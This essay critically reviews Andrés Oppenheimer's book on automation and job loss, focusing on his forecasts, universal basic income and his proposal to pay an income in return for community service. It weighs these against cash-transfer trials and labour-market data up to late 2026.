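# Andrés Oppenheimer on universal basic income, robot taxes and support for workers displaced by automation

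## Oppenheimer, his book and the job losses he expects

Andrés Oppenheimer is an Argentine-born journalist who writes a syndicated foreign affairs column for *The Miami Herald* and presents a programme on CNN en Español. He shared a Pulitzer Prize in 1987 as part of the Herald team that uncovered the Iran-Contra scandal. In 2018 he published *¡Sálvese quien pueda!* (roughly, "every man for himself"), a book about what will happen to people when machines take over their work. It came out in English in 2019 as *The Robots Are Coming!* Near the end of the book he asks how a country might support the people who lose out. He considers a universal basic income, which is a regular cash payment to everyone, with no means test or work requirement. He also suggests a version that people would earn through community service, and reports Bill Gates's idea of a tax on robots. How much a country needs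 any of these depends on how many jobs are lost, how quickly, and whether new ones replace them.

Oppenheimer researched the book as a reporter, travelling to research centres in Oxford, Silicon Valley, New York, Japan, South Korea and Israel, and to several countries in Europe and Latin America. He interviewed well-known specialists there and then, as he explains in the prologue, drew his own conclusions. In chapter 1 he checks into a Tokyo hotel where robot dinosaurs handle the front desk and two human employees run 100 rooms at night. One of the employees tells him that the hotel also employs people to repair the robots, which keep breaking down. The book mostly collects other people's evidence, so his forecast is only as strong as the studies and forecasters he relies on.

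Oppenheimer fears technological unemployment, in which machines or software eliminate jobs faster than new ones replace them. He accepts that, since the Industrial Revolution, people have always created more jobs than technology has destroyed, but he doubts whether they can keep doing so.

Part of the doubt is about speed. Chapter 1 lists how long various technologies took to reach a quarter of the US population: 46 years for electricity, 15 for the personal computer and four for Facebook. Gas lamplighters had decades to find another trade. In an interview for Americas Quarterly's *Is Latin America Ready for the Robot Revolution?*, Oppenheimer gave the modern example of a car-park cashier who loses her job to an automatic till overnight and "only has 24 hours to reinvent herself."

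Oppenheimer also expects automation to affect many industries at once, and here he relies on Martin Ford, a former Silicon Valley entrepreneur who campaigns for a universal basic income. Ford told him that automation used to affect one industry at a time, so displaced workers could move to another. Now, Ford argues, software that answers the phone, takes dictation and translates will replace clerks in every industry at the same time. He also worries that people without wages will buy less, leaving companies to compete for the few customers who still have money.

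Oppenheimer also points out how few people the new companies employ. AT&T had 758,611 workers in 1964, when it was the most valuable company in the United States, while Google's parent company had about 75,000 when he wrote. He compares Kodak, which had 145,000 employees at its height in 1988, with Instagram, which had 13. This is his weakest argument, because comparing two companies' payrolls doesn't show where the people who used to work in photography went. The optimists he interviews similarly object that indirect jobs should count too. They cite the 1.9 million American jobs that Apple credits to its app business, though Apple has an incentive to make that number large.

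### The 47% estimate

Oppenheimer was prompted to write the book by an estimate that 47% of US employment was in occupations at high risk of automation. The estimate comes from *The Future of Employment*, a 2013 paper by the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the engineer Michael Osborne, both at Oxford. They assessed how easily computers could do each of 702 occupations from a US Labor Department list. In chapter 1, Osborne tells Oppenheimer that they first labelled 70 occupations by hand, half of them easy to automate and half hard, then trained an algorithm on those examples and had it score the full list. Telemarketers scored 99%, and bank staff who process loans scored 98%. Frey and Osborne counted an occupation as high-risk if it scored above 70%.

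The 47% is an estimate of technical exposure to automation. It doesn't account for the cost of the machines, whether customers or regulators will accept them, or how many new jobs might appear. Frey and Osborne gave only a vague timeline of perhaps a decade or two.

The scores also depend heavily on how one describes a job. Frey and Osborne had labelled waitresses as safe because personal contact was essential to the work, but the algorithm ranked them among the most automatable workers. Osborne described the algorithm's result as a correction of their mistake. He may be right, but an algorithm that uses only a list of a job's features may also miss what customers are paying for.

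Oppenheimer isn't always careful with the number. In the first sentence of the prologue, he writes that 47% of US jobs are "at risk", but a few paragraphs later he describes the same study as "predicting that 47 percent of current jobs will disappear". Only the first claim is close to what Frey and Osborne found.

Oppenheimer also presents the views of people who doubt the figure. Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher known for his work on superintelligent machines, told him not to put much trust in any single percentage. Insurance agents rank near the top of most lists of occupations expected to disappear because on paper they gather and process data, but the agents Bostrom talks to spend their time negotiating, persuading people and playing golf with clients. Frey himself said he was forecasting polarisation in the job market more than joblessness, with a few new technology jobs and high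 demand for personal services that typically pay badly. Oppenheimer ends chapter 1 close to this position, concluding that some jobs will vanish and the great majority will change, a much milder forecast than the figure he started from.

### Why he expects poorer countries to suffer more

Oppenheimer thinks developing countries are the most exposed. He quotes World Bank estimates that automation threatens 77% of jobs in China and 64% in Argentina, against 47% in the United States. He cautions readers about these estimates, with good reason. The American share is the same as the Oxford figure and has the same limitation. It measures which work machines could do, but whether employers buy the machines depends on whether they cost less than the workers.

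According to figures from the consultancy Bain & Company cited in Americas Quarterly, an industrial robot cost as much as 5.3 years of a worker's salary in 2010 and 1.5 years' salary in 2016. Where salaries are low, the same robot takes longer to pay for itself, so a job in Argentina can last longer than one in Ohio even if it is easier to automate. Low salaries will protect jobs less if robots keep getting cheaper, a trend Oppenheimer calls irreversible.

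He also worries that Latin America's governments aren't ready. He told Americas Quarterly that he could count on one hand the presidents who knew what he was talking about. His example is Mauricio Macri, then president of Argentina, who was reportedly pleased by news of a $20 million brewery until he learned that it would employ 22 people. Robots were also scarcer in the region than in China, which had 97 for every 10,000 workers. Mexico had 36, and the rates in Argentina and Brazil were less than a third of China's.

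These points don't obviously belong together. If Latin American firms have bought few robots, then robots have so far displaced few Latin American workers. The job losses would have to come later, when the firms automate, or from abroad, as more automated competitors take their customers. Both are possible, but the first would call for support for displaced workers and the second for faster automation.

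### Two bad decades, then a better world

In the tenth and last chapter, Oppenheimer describes himself as moderately pessimistic about the medium term and optimistic about the long term. He expects a "social earthquake" in the two decades after he wrote, with unemployment growing among the least educated and inequality rising. He predicts that some of those left behind will spend their lives in virtual reality headsets or on drugs, and that others will join movements against robots. He saw an early sign of this in Las Vegas, where more than 50,000 hotel and casino workers voted in 2018 to strike, partly over automation. Their union told him it wanted retraining for displaced workers and a say in how employers used robots, not a ban on them.

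He argues that things will improve in two or three decades, once automation has raised productivity enough for societies to afford a basic income. People will work fewer hours at less tedious jobs and have more time for conversation, reading and music. Until then, he writes in the chapter's closing lines, the watchword will have to be the one in his title.

He therefore advises people to expect to study all their lives, and he thinks universities are turning into places of lifelong training, with online degrees that adults can take at home. He says young people should first find work they love and then check which parts of it have a future. This reverses the advice of Benjamin Pring, a consultant who told him that young people should look for big trends, such as biotechnology or cybersecurity, and follow them. Older workers, in his view, need a "plan B", and preferably a plan C. One of his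 examples is Richard Erde, a New Yorker who spent almost three decades as a computer programmer and then became an extra at the Metropolitan Opera.

Erde's story is cheering, but Oppenheimer is worried about other workers. He says supermarket cashiers, waiters and taxi drivers will have trouble becoming data analysts. Internet platforms are an obvious fallback for someone without savings, but he says many of the jobs on them are temporary, badly paid and without benefits. He calls the people who do them a new digital proletariat. The advice works best for people who already have an education and some money. Self-help won't be enough for the rest, which is why the book discusses income support.

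### Is the optimism earned?

Reviewers have objected that Oppenheimer asserts his optimism more than he supports it, and that he interviews few workers. The second complaint seems fair. In the opening and closing chapters, his long conversations are with academics, consultants, founders and futurists, while workers such as the assistant at the robot hotel and a Las Vegas cook explaining his vote appear only briefly. He covers forecasters' predictions about cashiers in detail but includes almost nothing about what cashiers did after the last round of automation.

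Oppenheimer has more of a defence against the first complaint, because chapter 1 contains historical evidence. Much of it comes from James Bessen, an economist at Boston University. The power looms that weavers had feared made cloth cheap, so people bought far more of it, and the number of textile workers quadrupled between 1830 and 1900. The number of bank machines in the United States rose from 60,000 in 1985 to 352,000 in 2002, while the number of bank employees serving the public also rose, from 485,000 to 527,000. The machines made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and tellers moved from counting money to selling loans. Oppenheimer therefore has a mechanism as well as a correlation, because automation lowers prices, lower prices raise demand, and meeting the extra demand takes people.

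But Oppenheimer himself writes in the prologue that there is "no guarantee" that the old pattern will hold, and in chapter 1 he notes that banks have now begun closing branches. By the end of chapter 10 he expects things to settle down for the better, "as has always happened in the past". In between, he doesn't answer Ford's argument that this wave will hit every industry together. Chapter 10 instead lists two centuries of progress: extreme poverty down from 84% of humanity in 1820 to 10%, much longer lives, and fewer hours spent on laundry. These are good reasons to think that technology makes people richer over time, but they don't show that the people it displaces find other work.

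Oppenheimer's best example, the decline of US farming, supports his hope that things will eventually work out but gives little reason to expect that in two or three decades. Farming's share of the population fell from 60% in 1850 to under 5% in 1970, and living standards rose. The shift took 120 years, long enough for most of the adjustment to happen between generations, as children took jobs their parents never had. Oppenheimer's whole case for alarm is that workers now will have less time to adjust.

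### The forecast in late 2026

Eight years after the Spanish edition, the job losses Oppenheimer expects haven't shown up in the American unemployment rate, which was 4% in November 2026, according to *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (Sellers, 2026). But the job market was weak that month. Payrolls shrank when forecasters had expected 86,000 new jobs, the labour force lost 178,000 people, and the average spell of unemployment reached 27.4 weeks, the longest since December 2021.

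Economists at the bank Goldman Sachs have tried to isolate AI's part in job losses. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reports their count of 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. The count misses hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. Goldman's own model, which is meant to capture the net effect, put the loss at about 11,000 jobs a month in the affected industries as of June. The bank also estimates that construction work tied to data centres is running 319,000 jobs above trend. One can't simply subtract the losses from this figure, because it is a deviation from a trend and the work ends when the buildings are finished. Layoffs blamed on AI have also dropped sharply, from a record 38,579 in May to 1,265 in October.

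None of this settles whether Oppenheimer was wrong or early, since the two bad decades he expects run to about 2038. Goldman's economists believe the layoff wave is merely late (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*). They reason that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns, and they think AI could eventually displace one worker in 11 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). If they are right, we should expect a quiet labour market before a recession.

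Oppenheimer also hedges in the English prologue, where he warns readers not to be fooled by low unemployment in 2018 because the harm might come as a gradual fall in wages instead. Sellers reports that hourly pay rose 3% in the year to November, while prices rose 3.7% in the year to September, which would fit that forecast. But prices can rise faster than pay for many reasons, and a forecast that either job losses or falling wages would confirm is hard to disprove.

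Oppenheimer's forecast looks less accurate on who gets hurt first. He expected people with the least education to be hurt most, although he warned that lawyers, accountants and journalists weren't safe either. Goldman finds the drag on employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs, Lichtenberg reports, and unemployment among young tech workers is now higher than among tech workers in general. Some of the people in trouble had followed the kind of trend that Pring recommended.

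## Universal basic income: the arguments and trials he reports

Oppenheimer covers the supporters and critics of a universal basic income, along with half a dozen trials, in a few pages of chapter 10. He discusses the trials too hastily. Most of them didn't test a universal payment, and he misdescribes the one with the most striking result.

### Why its supporters want it

Mark Zuckerberg, the founder of Facebook, told Harvard graduates in 2017 that automation was eliminating many jobs. He proposed exploring a basic income as a cushion that would let everyone try new things. By his argument, people who know they can pay the rent can risk retraining or starting a business that might fail, whether or not jobs are disappearing.

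The economist Joseph Hanlon argues that poor people lack cash, not intelligence. As Oppenheimer explains it, someone who spends all their energy finding the next meal can't plan more than a few hours ahead, and so stays poor. GiveDirectly, a charity that gives money to poor households in Kenya, says cash is cheaper and less wasteful than the aid governments provide now. Oppenheimer also reports the hope that governments would save on health care and drug treatment if people had enough to eat and could learn a trade.

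Hanlon and GiveDirectly offer good reasons for giving money to poor people, but they don't show that everyone should get it. An income-tested payment, which shrinks as the recipient's other income rises, would also relieve a shortage of cash. Oppenheimer's history also blurs the distinction between paying the poor and paying everyone. He credits the sixteenth-century humanist Juan Luis Vives with proposing a regular payment to everyone, but Vives wanted Bruges to support its poor and make those who could work do so.

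Peter Diamandis, co-founder of Singularity University in Silicon Valley, is a weaker supporter of a basic income than Oppenheimer suggests. Oppenheimer writes that even techno-optimists like Diamandis are enthusiastic about it as a remedy for technological unemployment. Yet a few pages earlier he quotes Diamandis predicting that a basic income will probably come, but won't help much while people's outlook stays centred on their jobs. Diamandis then admits that he has no answer. He sounds resigned to the policy, and his doubt is close to the critics' main objection.

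### Dauphin and London

Oppenheimer's evidence that a basic income works comes from Dauphin, a small Canadian town, and from 13 homeless people in London. In his notes, he cites only a 2017 article on Singularity Hub, a website run by Diamandis's university, for both examples and for Hanlon's remark.

Between 1974 and 1979, the Canadian and Manitoban governments guaranteed the people of Dauphin a minimum income, which Battistoni (2019), in *Luces y sombras del ingreso básico universal*, puts at about $19,000 a year for a family of four. The payment was income-tested. Households with no other income received the full amount, and the payment fell by 50 cents for each dollar a household earned, so better-off families got nothing. Battistoni writes that a new Conservative government dropped the experiment in 1979 without analysing the results. The findings that Oppenheimer repeats came decades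 later, when the economist Evelyn Forget examined the town's health records. She found that hospital admissions had fallen by 8.5% relative to a comparison group, especially for accidents and mental health, and that more teenagers had stayed on for the last year of school.

A newer American trial gives less reason to hope for savings on health care. The OpenResearch study, which Sam Altman of OpenAI helped to fund, paid 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years. Its health researchers, quoted in The Editors' *How “Effective” Is Guaranteed Income?*, found no gains in physical health. Recipients' mental health improved at first, but by the second year it was no better than the control group's.

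Oppenheimer's London story is much less accurate. He writes that 13 people sleeping on the streets each got the equivalent of $4,500 in cash, with no conditions, and that 11 of them were living indoors a year later. According to Hough and Rice's (2010) evaluation, *Providing personalised support to rough sleepers*, the homelessness charity Broadway approached the 15 people in the City of London whom outreach workers had found hardest to help, who had slept rough for between four and 45 years. Thirteen accepted. Each had to draw up a plan with a broker and get the local authority to agree to it, and could spend the money only on things that would help them move indoors and stay there. They didn't get a lump sum, and the charity didn't tell them how much money was available. The scheme allowed £3,000 a person, but average spending in the first year was £794.

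Eleven people moved into accommodation. Four of these moves failed because people left or were imprisoned, and seven people were still housed 13 months after the scheme began. That is an impressive result for people who had refused hostels for years, but the money doesn't explain all of it. A full-time coordinator met people where they chose and spent far more time with them than outreach workers usually could. Hough and Rice conclude that this support mattered as much as the budget. The scheme had no control group, and the City, with police involvement, was pressing people to leave the streets over the same period. One person moved indoors because free food had become scarce. The scheme's only drug user sold what he had bought with his budget and spent the money on drugs.

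Researchers are now testing something closer to what Oppenheimer thought had happened. The Centre for Homelessness Impact's *Groundbreaking study begins to reveal how £2,000 grant helps people escape homelessness* (2025) describes a trial in London and Belfast. In all, 250 people with recent experience of homelessness agreed to join. Early recipients bought furniture, paid for courses or got a second-hand car to drive their children to school. These are only first observations, but they count against the fear that homeless people would waste the money.

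### The trials of 2018

Oppenheimer also lists experiments that were running or about to start as he finished the book. He groups them as basic income trials, but only the Kenyan one paid every adult in a community.

| Trial | Who received money | Payment | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockton, California | 125 adults from neighbourhoods at or below the city's median income | $500 a month | Ran for two years, from 2019 to 2021 |
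| Ontario, Canada | About 4,000 people on low incomes | Up to C$16,989 a year for a single person, minus half of any earnings | A new provincial government cancelled it in July 2018; payments stopped in March 2019 |
| Finland | 2,000 unemployed people | €560 a month, which they kept if they found work | Finished on schedule at the end of 2018; the government didn't extend it |
| Kenya | Every adult in selected villages | About $22.50 a month | Two-year payments have finished; 12-year payments continue |

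The Ontario trial ended too early for the planned evaluation, and Oppenheimer doesn't mention that it reduced payments to participants who had earnings. In Stockton, the share of recipients in full-time work rose from 28% to 40% in the first year, while the comparison group's share rose from 32% to 37%. The pandemic then disrupted the second year. Finnish recipients worked about six days more than the control group in the year to October 2018, but a change to the country's unemployment rules complicated the comparison.

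GiveDirectly's Kenyan experiment is the best test of a universal payment. The economist Abhijit Banerjee and his colleagues reported in 2023 that recipients hadn't worked less overall, though some had moved from wage labour into their own small businesses. That fits Zuckerberg's argument. But $22.50 a month buys a lot in a Kenyan village, and people there lack the money for stock or tools, which is a different problem from the one a laid-off cashier in Miami faces.

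### McAfee and Brynjolfsson's objection

The critics in Oppenheimer's account predict that recipients would drink, take drugs or idle, and that poor street vendors would stop selling. He fairly calls this speculation. He gives more space to an objection from Andrew McAfee and Erik Brynjolfsson, the MIT researchers who wrote *The Second Machine Age*. It comes from "Human Work in the Robotic Future", a *Foreign Affairs* article that the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy announced in July 2016 in *Andrew McAfee and Erik Brynjolfsson Offer a Roadmap for Automation* (2016).

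According to Oppenheimer, McAfee and Brynjolfsson begin with the cost of a basic income, which they think would make it hard to pass in the United States. They also fear that many recipients would stop working and would suffer for it even if they had enough money, because people need a purpose. They argue that joblessness causes more social trouble than poverty does. Neighbourhoods with high unemployment often have more divorce, addiction and suicide than places where people work for very little. They conclude that governments should pay people to work.

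They propose a wage subsidy, a tax credit or payment that raises the income of people in low-paid work. Pethokoukis (2016), in *The robots are rising, but don’t assume a jobless future*, quotes their recommendation to expand the Earned Income Tax Credit. This American scheme then paid up to $6,242 a year to a family with three or more children, and it paid only people with earnings. Oppenheimer calls it a tax exemption, but the credit also pays workers who owe no income tax.

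The comparison between neighbourhoods is the weakest part of the argument. Places that lose their employers also lose income, shops and many of their young people, so idleness alone can't explain their troubles. McAfee and Brynjolfsson themselves say the problems have many causes. Losing a job is also different from choosing to work a few hours less with the help of a monthly payment.

The two researchers are also less opposed to a basic income than Oppenheimer makes them sound. Pethokoukis presents their advice as suited to an economy that still has jobs, because a jobless one probably wasn't imminent. In slides from January 2017, McAfee (2017) listed a basic income and a larger tax credit among the rival remedies for automation, and said the answer depended on whom one asked. Brynjolfsson believes a basic income will eventually be necessary, according to Naked Capitalism's *Robots, Universal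 Basic Income, and the Welfare State* (2017). Much of their disagreement with its supporters seems to be about timing. A wage subsidy works well while employers are hiring, but it gives nothing to people who can't find a job, the group Oppenheimer worries about most.

### Do people stop working?

Since 2018, researchers have learned most about whether recipients would stop working. The strongest evidence comes from the OpenResearch study, because few participants dropped out and the researchers could check participants' answers against official records. In *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) compared the 1,000 recipients with 2,000 similar people who got $50 a month. Participants were aged 21 to 40, lived in Texas or Illinois and had an average household income of $29,900. The recipients' larger payment raised household income by about 40%.

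In the January 2026 revision of their paper, Vivalt and colleagues report that the payments lowered labour market participation by 4.1 percentage points. Recipients worked one to two hours less a week, and their partners cut back by a similar amount. For every dollar a household received, its other income fell by about 28 cents. OpenResearch's *Key Findings* reports that employment fell by roughly four percentage points among recipients under 30 and did not change significantly among those over 30, though the researchers treat these age comparisons as exploratory.

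These results fit poorly with Zuckerberg's argument. Recipients mainly used the extra time for leisure. They became more interested in starting a business and more willing to take financial risks, but not significantly more of them started one. They didn't find better jobs or earn significantly more degrees either. Some of these benefits may take longer than three years to appear. Recipients were happier in the first year, then returned to the control group's level. According to Vivalt and colleagues, they seemed to value work more than the control group did.

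A German trial found less change. From June 2021 to May 2024, the charity Mein Grundeinkommen paid 122 people €1,200 a month, funded by around 140,000 private donors (DIW Berlin, *Basic Income Pilot Project*). *Basic Income and Labor Supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) found no effect on whether people worked, a small and statistically insignificant shift towards part-time jobs, and slightly more enrolment in training or education. Recipients saved about a third of the money and gave nearly 8% to charity or to other people (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, *Pilotprojekt Grundeinkommen*). Unlike the American recipients, they also had substantially better mental health (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025, *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency*).

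But the German analysis covered 107 recipients, so a fall like the one in the American study would amount to about four people. The participants were also unusually secure. KVIA reports that they were between 21 and 40, lived alone and already earned at least €1,100 a month. People like this have little reason to give up a career for three years of payments.

Reviews of the many smaller American pilots disagree, partly because they count differently. In *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*, a paper for the free-market American Enterprise Institute, Corinth and Mayhew (2026) identified 122 pilots since 2017, of which 30 were randomised trials with published results on employment. Employment rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points in those 30 trials, but individual results ranged from a fall of 18.9 points to a rise of 20. Half of the trials had 151 recipients or fewer,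 so much of that range is probably due to chance. In the four largest trials, which included more than half of all recipients, employment fell by an average of 3.2 points.

Supporters of cash payments read the record more favourably. Landry (2024), in *Guaranteed Income Pilots*, a report for the Jain Family Institute, concludes that the average effect is consistent with no appreciable disincentive to work. The Economic Security Project's *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026) goes further and argues that cash strengthens employment, citing a substantial rise in full-time work in nearly 60% of the programmes it counted. The organisation campaigns for guaranteed income and helped fund the Stockton pilot. Its tally also mixes randomised trials with weaker designs and participants' own accounts, and gives a pilot with 100 recipients the same weight as one with 1,000.

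The larger trials deserve more weight, though not all of them are good. The biggest, in Los Angeles, lost 55% of its original sample, and people who stop answering surveys may differ from those who continue. The best estimate for the United States is that $1,000 a month makes people work a little less. McAfee and Brynjolfsson were right about the direction of the effect, but the trials do little to support the fear that recipients would leave work in large numbers.

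### Temporary money in a working economy

All of these findings come from places where most people who wanted a job could find one, and nearly all involve temporary payments. People who know the money will stop in three years have good reason to keep their jobs, but more of them might quit if it were paid for life. Alaska has paid its residents a permanent, universal dividend from oil revenue since 1982, and economists disagree about whether it has reduced work at all. But the dividend was only $1,606 in 2019. Corinth and Mayhew cite a study of American lottery winners who earned 52 cents less for each extra dollar of unearned income. The effect of a generous lifelong basic income might fall anywhere in the wide range between these two results.

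The strength of the job market may also matter. Recipients in the OpenResearch study cut their work more in Texas than in Illinois, where employment was growing much more slowly. Vivalt and colleagues suggest that people in a booming area may feel able to leave a job because they expect to find another quickly. This evidence is only suggestive, because they hadn't planned the comparison and Texas also has lower living costs and less generous benefits. If they are right, people would be less likely to quit when work was scarce, and a trial in good times would overstate how many would quit.

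A small trial also doesn't change the rest of the economy. A thousand recipients spread across 19 counties are too few to make employers raise wages or landlords raise rents, and nobody raised their taxes to fund the payments. A national scheme could raise wages, rents and taxes.

The bigger difficulty is that people who have lost their work to machines have no job to quit, so it makes little sense to ask whether a basic income would tempt them to. They need to know whether they could live on it. According to an article collected by the Economic Security Project, the pilots usually pay at most about $1,000 a month, which is too little to replace a wage. If jobs were scarce, the fall in working hours that counts as a drawback in the trials might even be useful, because one person's shorter week could leave work for someone else.

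The trials also haven't tested McAfee and Brynjolfsson's deeper worry, that people with enough money but no work would be unable to cope. The German participants' mental health improved, but most of them had jobs. The Finns were unemployed when their trial began and reported greater well-being than the control group, which is mildly encouraging. But they received the money for only two years, in a country where they could still hope to find work.

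One argument for a basic income depends less on the trials. Fortune (2026) reports that Ioana Marinescu, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, considers a basic income a pragmatic response to AI because nobody knows how many people will lose their jobs or for how long. American unemployment insurance requires a record of previous work, which a young person shut out of a first job doesn't have. A universal payment would reach that person without requiring an accurate forecast of job losses, but it would also go to millions of people who had lost nothing.

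## His own proposal: a basic income in return for community service

Oppenheimer asks who is right, the supporters of a basic income or McAfee and Brynjolfsson, who think joblessness harms people even when they have money. He suggests that the answer may lie in improving Latin America's conditional cash transfers. Governments there have run these programs, which pay poor households that meet set conditions, for more than 20 years.

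Mexico began its national programme in 1997, and Brazil merged several smaller ones into Bolsa Família in 2003. Both governments selected families by income or living conditions and paid them every month or two, usually through the mother. In return, families had to send their children to school, have them vaccinated and take them for health checks. Parents didn't have to work for the money. The governments wanted the payments to relieve poverty immediately and the schooling to keep the children from being poor later in life.

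Oppenheimer complains that these programmes have often become disguised political handouts, with conditions that are not enforced. If so, that is a bad sign for his own idea, because community service such as tidying parks would be harder to check than school attendance, which teachers already record.

### Do recipients keep working?

Ferdinando Regalia, a poverty specialist at the Inter-American Development Bank, told Oppenheimer that most people who receive these transfers have gone on selling tortillas in the street or minding parked cars. Contrary to what sceptics think, he said, they don't spend the money on alcohol or drugs. He thinks they lack formal jobs because they lack schooling, and that the solution is better education.

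Most of the evidence from before Oppenheimer's book supports Regalia. In *Debunking the Stereotype of the Lazy Welfare Recipient*, Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues (2017) reanalysed seven randomised trials of government cash transfers in six developing countries and found no systematic evidence that the money discouraged work. The six included Mexico but not Brazil, as Ribeiro notes in *Do government income transfer programs tend to discourage work?* In the 2015 version of the paper, the pooled results showed a fall of about one percentage point in work inside the household and no change in work outside it. Regalia also seems to be right about alcohol. Across Latin America, Africa and Asia, families that received transfers spent less on alcohol and tobacco on average.

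Correio da Manhã (2026) reports that in 2012 Dilma Rousseff's government in Brazil began topping up the incomes of families who were still in extreme poverty after their ordinary Bolsa Família payment. Best, Lobel and Neto (2026), in *Cash Transfers and Productive Inclusion*, estimate that this raised employment by 5%, while hospital admissions fell by 8% and deaths by 14%. Their explanation is that people who are hungry or ill can't work much, and money can help with both, which resembles Joseph Hanlon's argument that poor people lack cash. But this mechanism depends on extreme poverty, so it probably wouldn't do much for a laid-off bank clerk.

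Regalia's account of formal jobs is less convincing, because poor schooling isn't the only thing keeping recipients out of them. *The Anatomy of Behavioral Responses to Social Assistance when Informal Employment is High* (Bergolo and Cruces, 2020) compared Uruguayan households on either side of the poverty score that qualified them for a conditional transfer. The transfer reduced participation in formal work by about six percentage points, or 13%, and by 8.7 points among single mothers. A likely reason is that a government can see a registered wage and withdraw the benefit, but can't easily see what someone earns selling tortillas. A basic income would avoid this disincentive, because people would keep it whatever they earned.

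Larger payments may also have larger effects. Bolsa Família's average benefit rose from 190 reais in 2019 to 670 in 2023, or from about 15% of median earnings to 35%, according to *Estudo da FGV revela impacto negativo do Bolsa-Família sobre mercado de trabalho* (2025) by Findes, a Brazilian industry federation whose members have an interest in the subject. Findes summarises research from the Getulio Vargas Foundation that found harm to the labour market after the increase, whereas studies up to 2019 had found none.

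*Os efeitos do Programa Bolsa Família(PBF) no mercado de trabalho*, which uses survey data from 2023, also finds that recipients were less likely to have a job, especially a formal one, and worked fewer hours. That comparison is hard to interpret because families qualify by having low incomes, and people without jobs are more likely to have low incomes. Still, Regalia was describing modest payments, which differ from a basic income large enough to replace a lost wage.

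### Five hours a week

Oppenheimer proposes giving adults a basic income in return for spending part of their time on community service. Someone with little schooling might clean a park for five hours a week, while someone with more education might teach maths to a child who has fallen behind at school. Many struggling pupils could then have a private tutor, which he calls a luxury only the rich can afford today.

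Oppenheimer put the idea to Regalia, who didn't object in principle but feared that a state-run scheme would be expensive and create a large bureaucracy. Regalia said it might work in Finland or Canada, but he wasn't sure about Latin America. Oppenheimer answers that governments often wouldn't need many inspectors. The park keeper could certify that someone had picked up leaves for five hours, and the child's family or teacher could sign for the lessons. He admits that rich people might pay a family a few dollars for a false signature. But he says that this would at least transfer some money to the poor, and that some families might prefer the lessons.

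Oppenheimer doesn't lay his argument out in steps. It seems to need five premises:

1. Cash relieves want.
2. Idleness harms people, even if they have enough to live on.
3. Community service can give them some of the purpose they would have got from a job.
4. People enjoy helping others, so a duty to help needn't feel like a punishment.
5. Checking that they have done it can be cheap.

The Latin American programmes are good evidence for the premise about cash. The premise about idleness is plausible but unproven. Even if idleness is as harmful as McAfee and Brynjolfsson think, five hours of service leaves most of the week empty. A job also provides colleagues, a routine and some social standing, and an unemployed accountant who spends those hours raking leaves won't get much of that. Tutoring seems more promising, since the accountant would be using a skill and could watch a child improve.

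Research on volunteering is somewhat encouraging. *Exploring the Effects of Volunteering on the Social, Mental, and Physical Health and Well-being of Volunteers*, which summarises earlier reviews, reports that volunteering generally improves well-being, though often only slightly. There is some evidence that it improves quality of life only if volunteers feel appreciated. *Volunteering Predicts Mixed Outcomes on Subjective Wellbeing* reports consistent links with less depression and distress, but little evidence of greater happiness. However, volunteers choose to help and can stop whenever they want, which might not be true of participants in Oppenheimer's scheme.

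### Choosing to help and having to

Oppenheimer argues that it isn't naive to think countries could require community service, because doing good activates parts of the brain that produce pleasure. His main evidence is a 2006 article, "It's good to give", about a study in which researchers scanned people's brains while they decided whether to donate to charity. The study was probably by the neuroscientist Jorge Moll and his colleagues. *The Role of Self-Blaming Moral Emotions in Major Depression and Their Impact on Social-Economical Decision Making* describes Moll's finding that the ventral striatum, a region involved in processing rewards, was active both when people donated and when they received money.

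Facundo Manes, an Argentine neurologist, told Oppenheimer that generosity activates the same reward systems as cocaine, a cheeseburger or money. Oppenheimer adds the story of a gorilla at a Chicago zoo that picked up an unconscious three-year-old boy in 1996 and carried him to a door where keepers and paramedics were waiting. He also cites Gilbert Roberts, a researcher at Newcastle University, who found that members of a group see people who cooperate as more attractive.

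These examples all involve voluntary help. Roberts's finding may even count against a compulsory scheme. Picking up litter can earn a person admiration if their neighbours think they chose to do it, but much less if everyone on the street has to do it to get paid.

Harbaugh, Mayr and Burghart (2007) compared voluntary and compulsory giving in *Neural Responses to Taxation and Voluntary Giving Reveal Motives for Charitable Donations*. They gave 19 women $100 each and scanned their brains during a series of possible transfers to a local food bank. The women could accept or refuse the transfer in half the trials, while in the other half it was compulsory, like a tax, and they could only acknowledge it.

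Compulsory transfers to the food bank also activated the reward areas, so Oppenheimer is right that people can take some pleasure in a contribution they have to make. But the women were about 10% more satisfied when they had a choice, and several reward areas were more active. Part of this difference remained after the researchers allowed for the money the women saved by refusing. The women refused 55% of the voluntary transfers that would have cost them money and helped the charity, so the food bank received about 10% less than under compulsion. By analogy, people would do more community service if it were compulsory, but they would enjoy it less.

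In *Neural Responses to Mandatory and Voluntary Donation Impact Charitable Giving Decisions* (2021), Zhang, Ding and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 27 students in China, using electrodes on the scalp. Voluntary donations produced a larger late brain response than mandatory ones, which the researchers interpret as stronger emotional arousal. The students also cared how much good their sacrifice did, accepting about 35 of 40 voluntary donations when the charity would receive more than they gave up, but only about nine of 40 when it would receive less. If people feel the same way about their time, they will resent pointless service, such as raking a park that is already clean.

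Both experiments are small, and both involve money that the participants had only just received. Pressing a button to acknowledge a transfer is very different from turning up at a park every week. If people do enjoy helping, a government could pay them a basic income and invite them to volunteer, a policy the brain studies support better than they support requiring service.

### Who signs the form?

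Oppenheimer doesn't say how much he would pay. At $6,000 a year, the amount Stockton paid in its trial, participants working five hours a week (260 hours a year) would receive about $23 an hour. Few park cleaners in Latin America or the United States earn that much, so most of the payment would be a grant, with the service as a token contribution.

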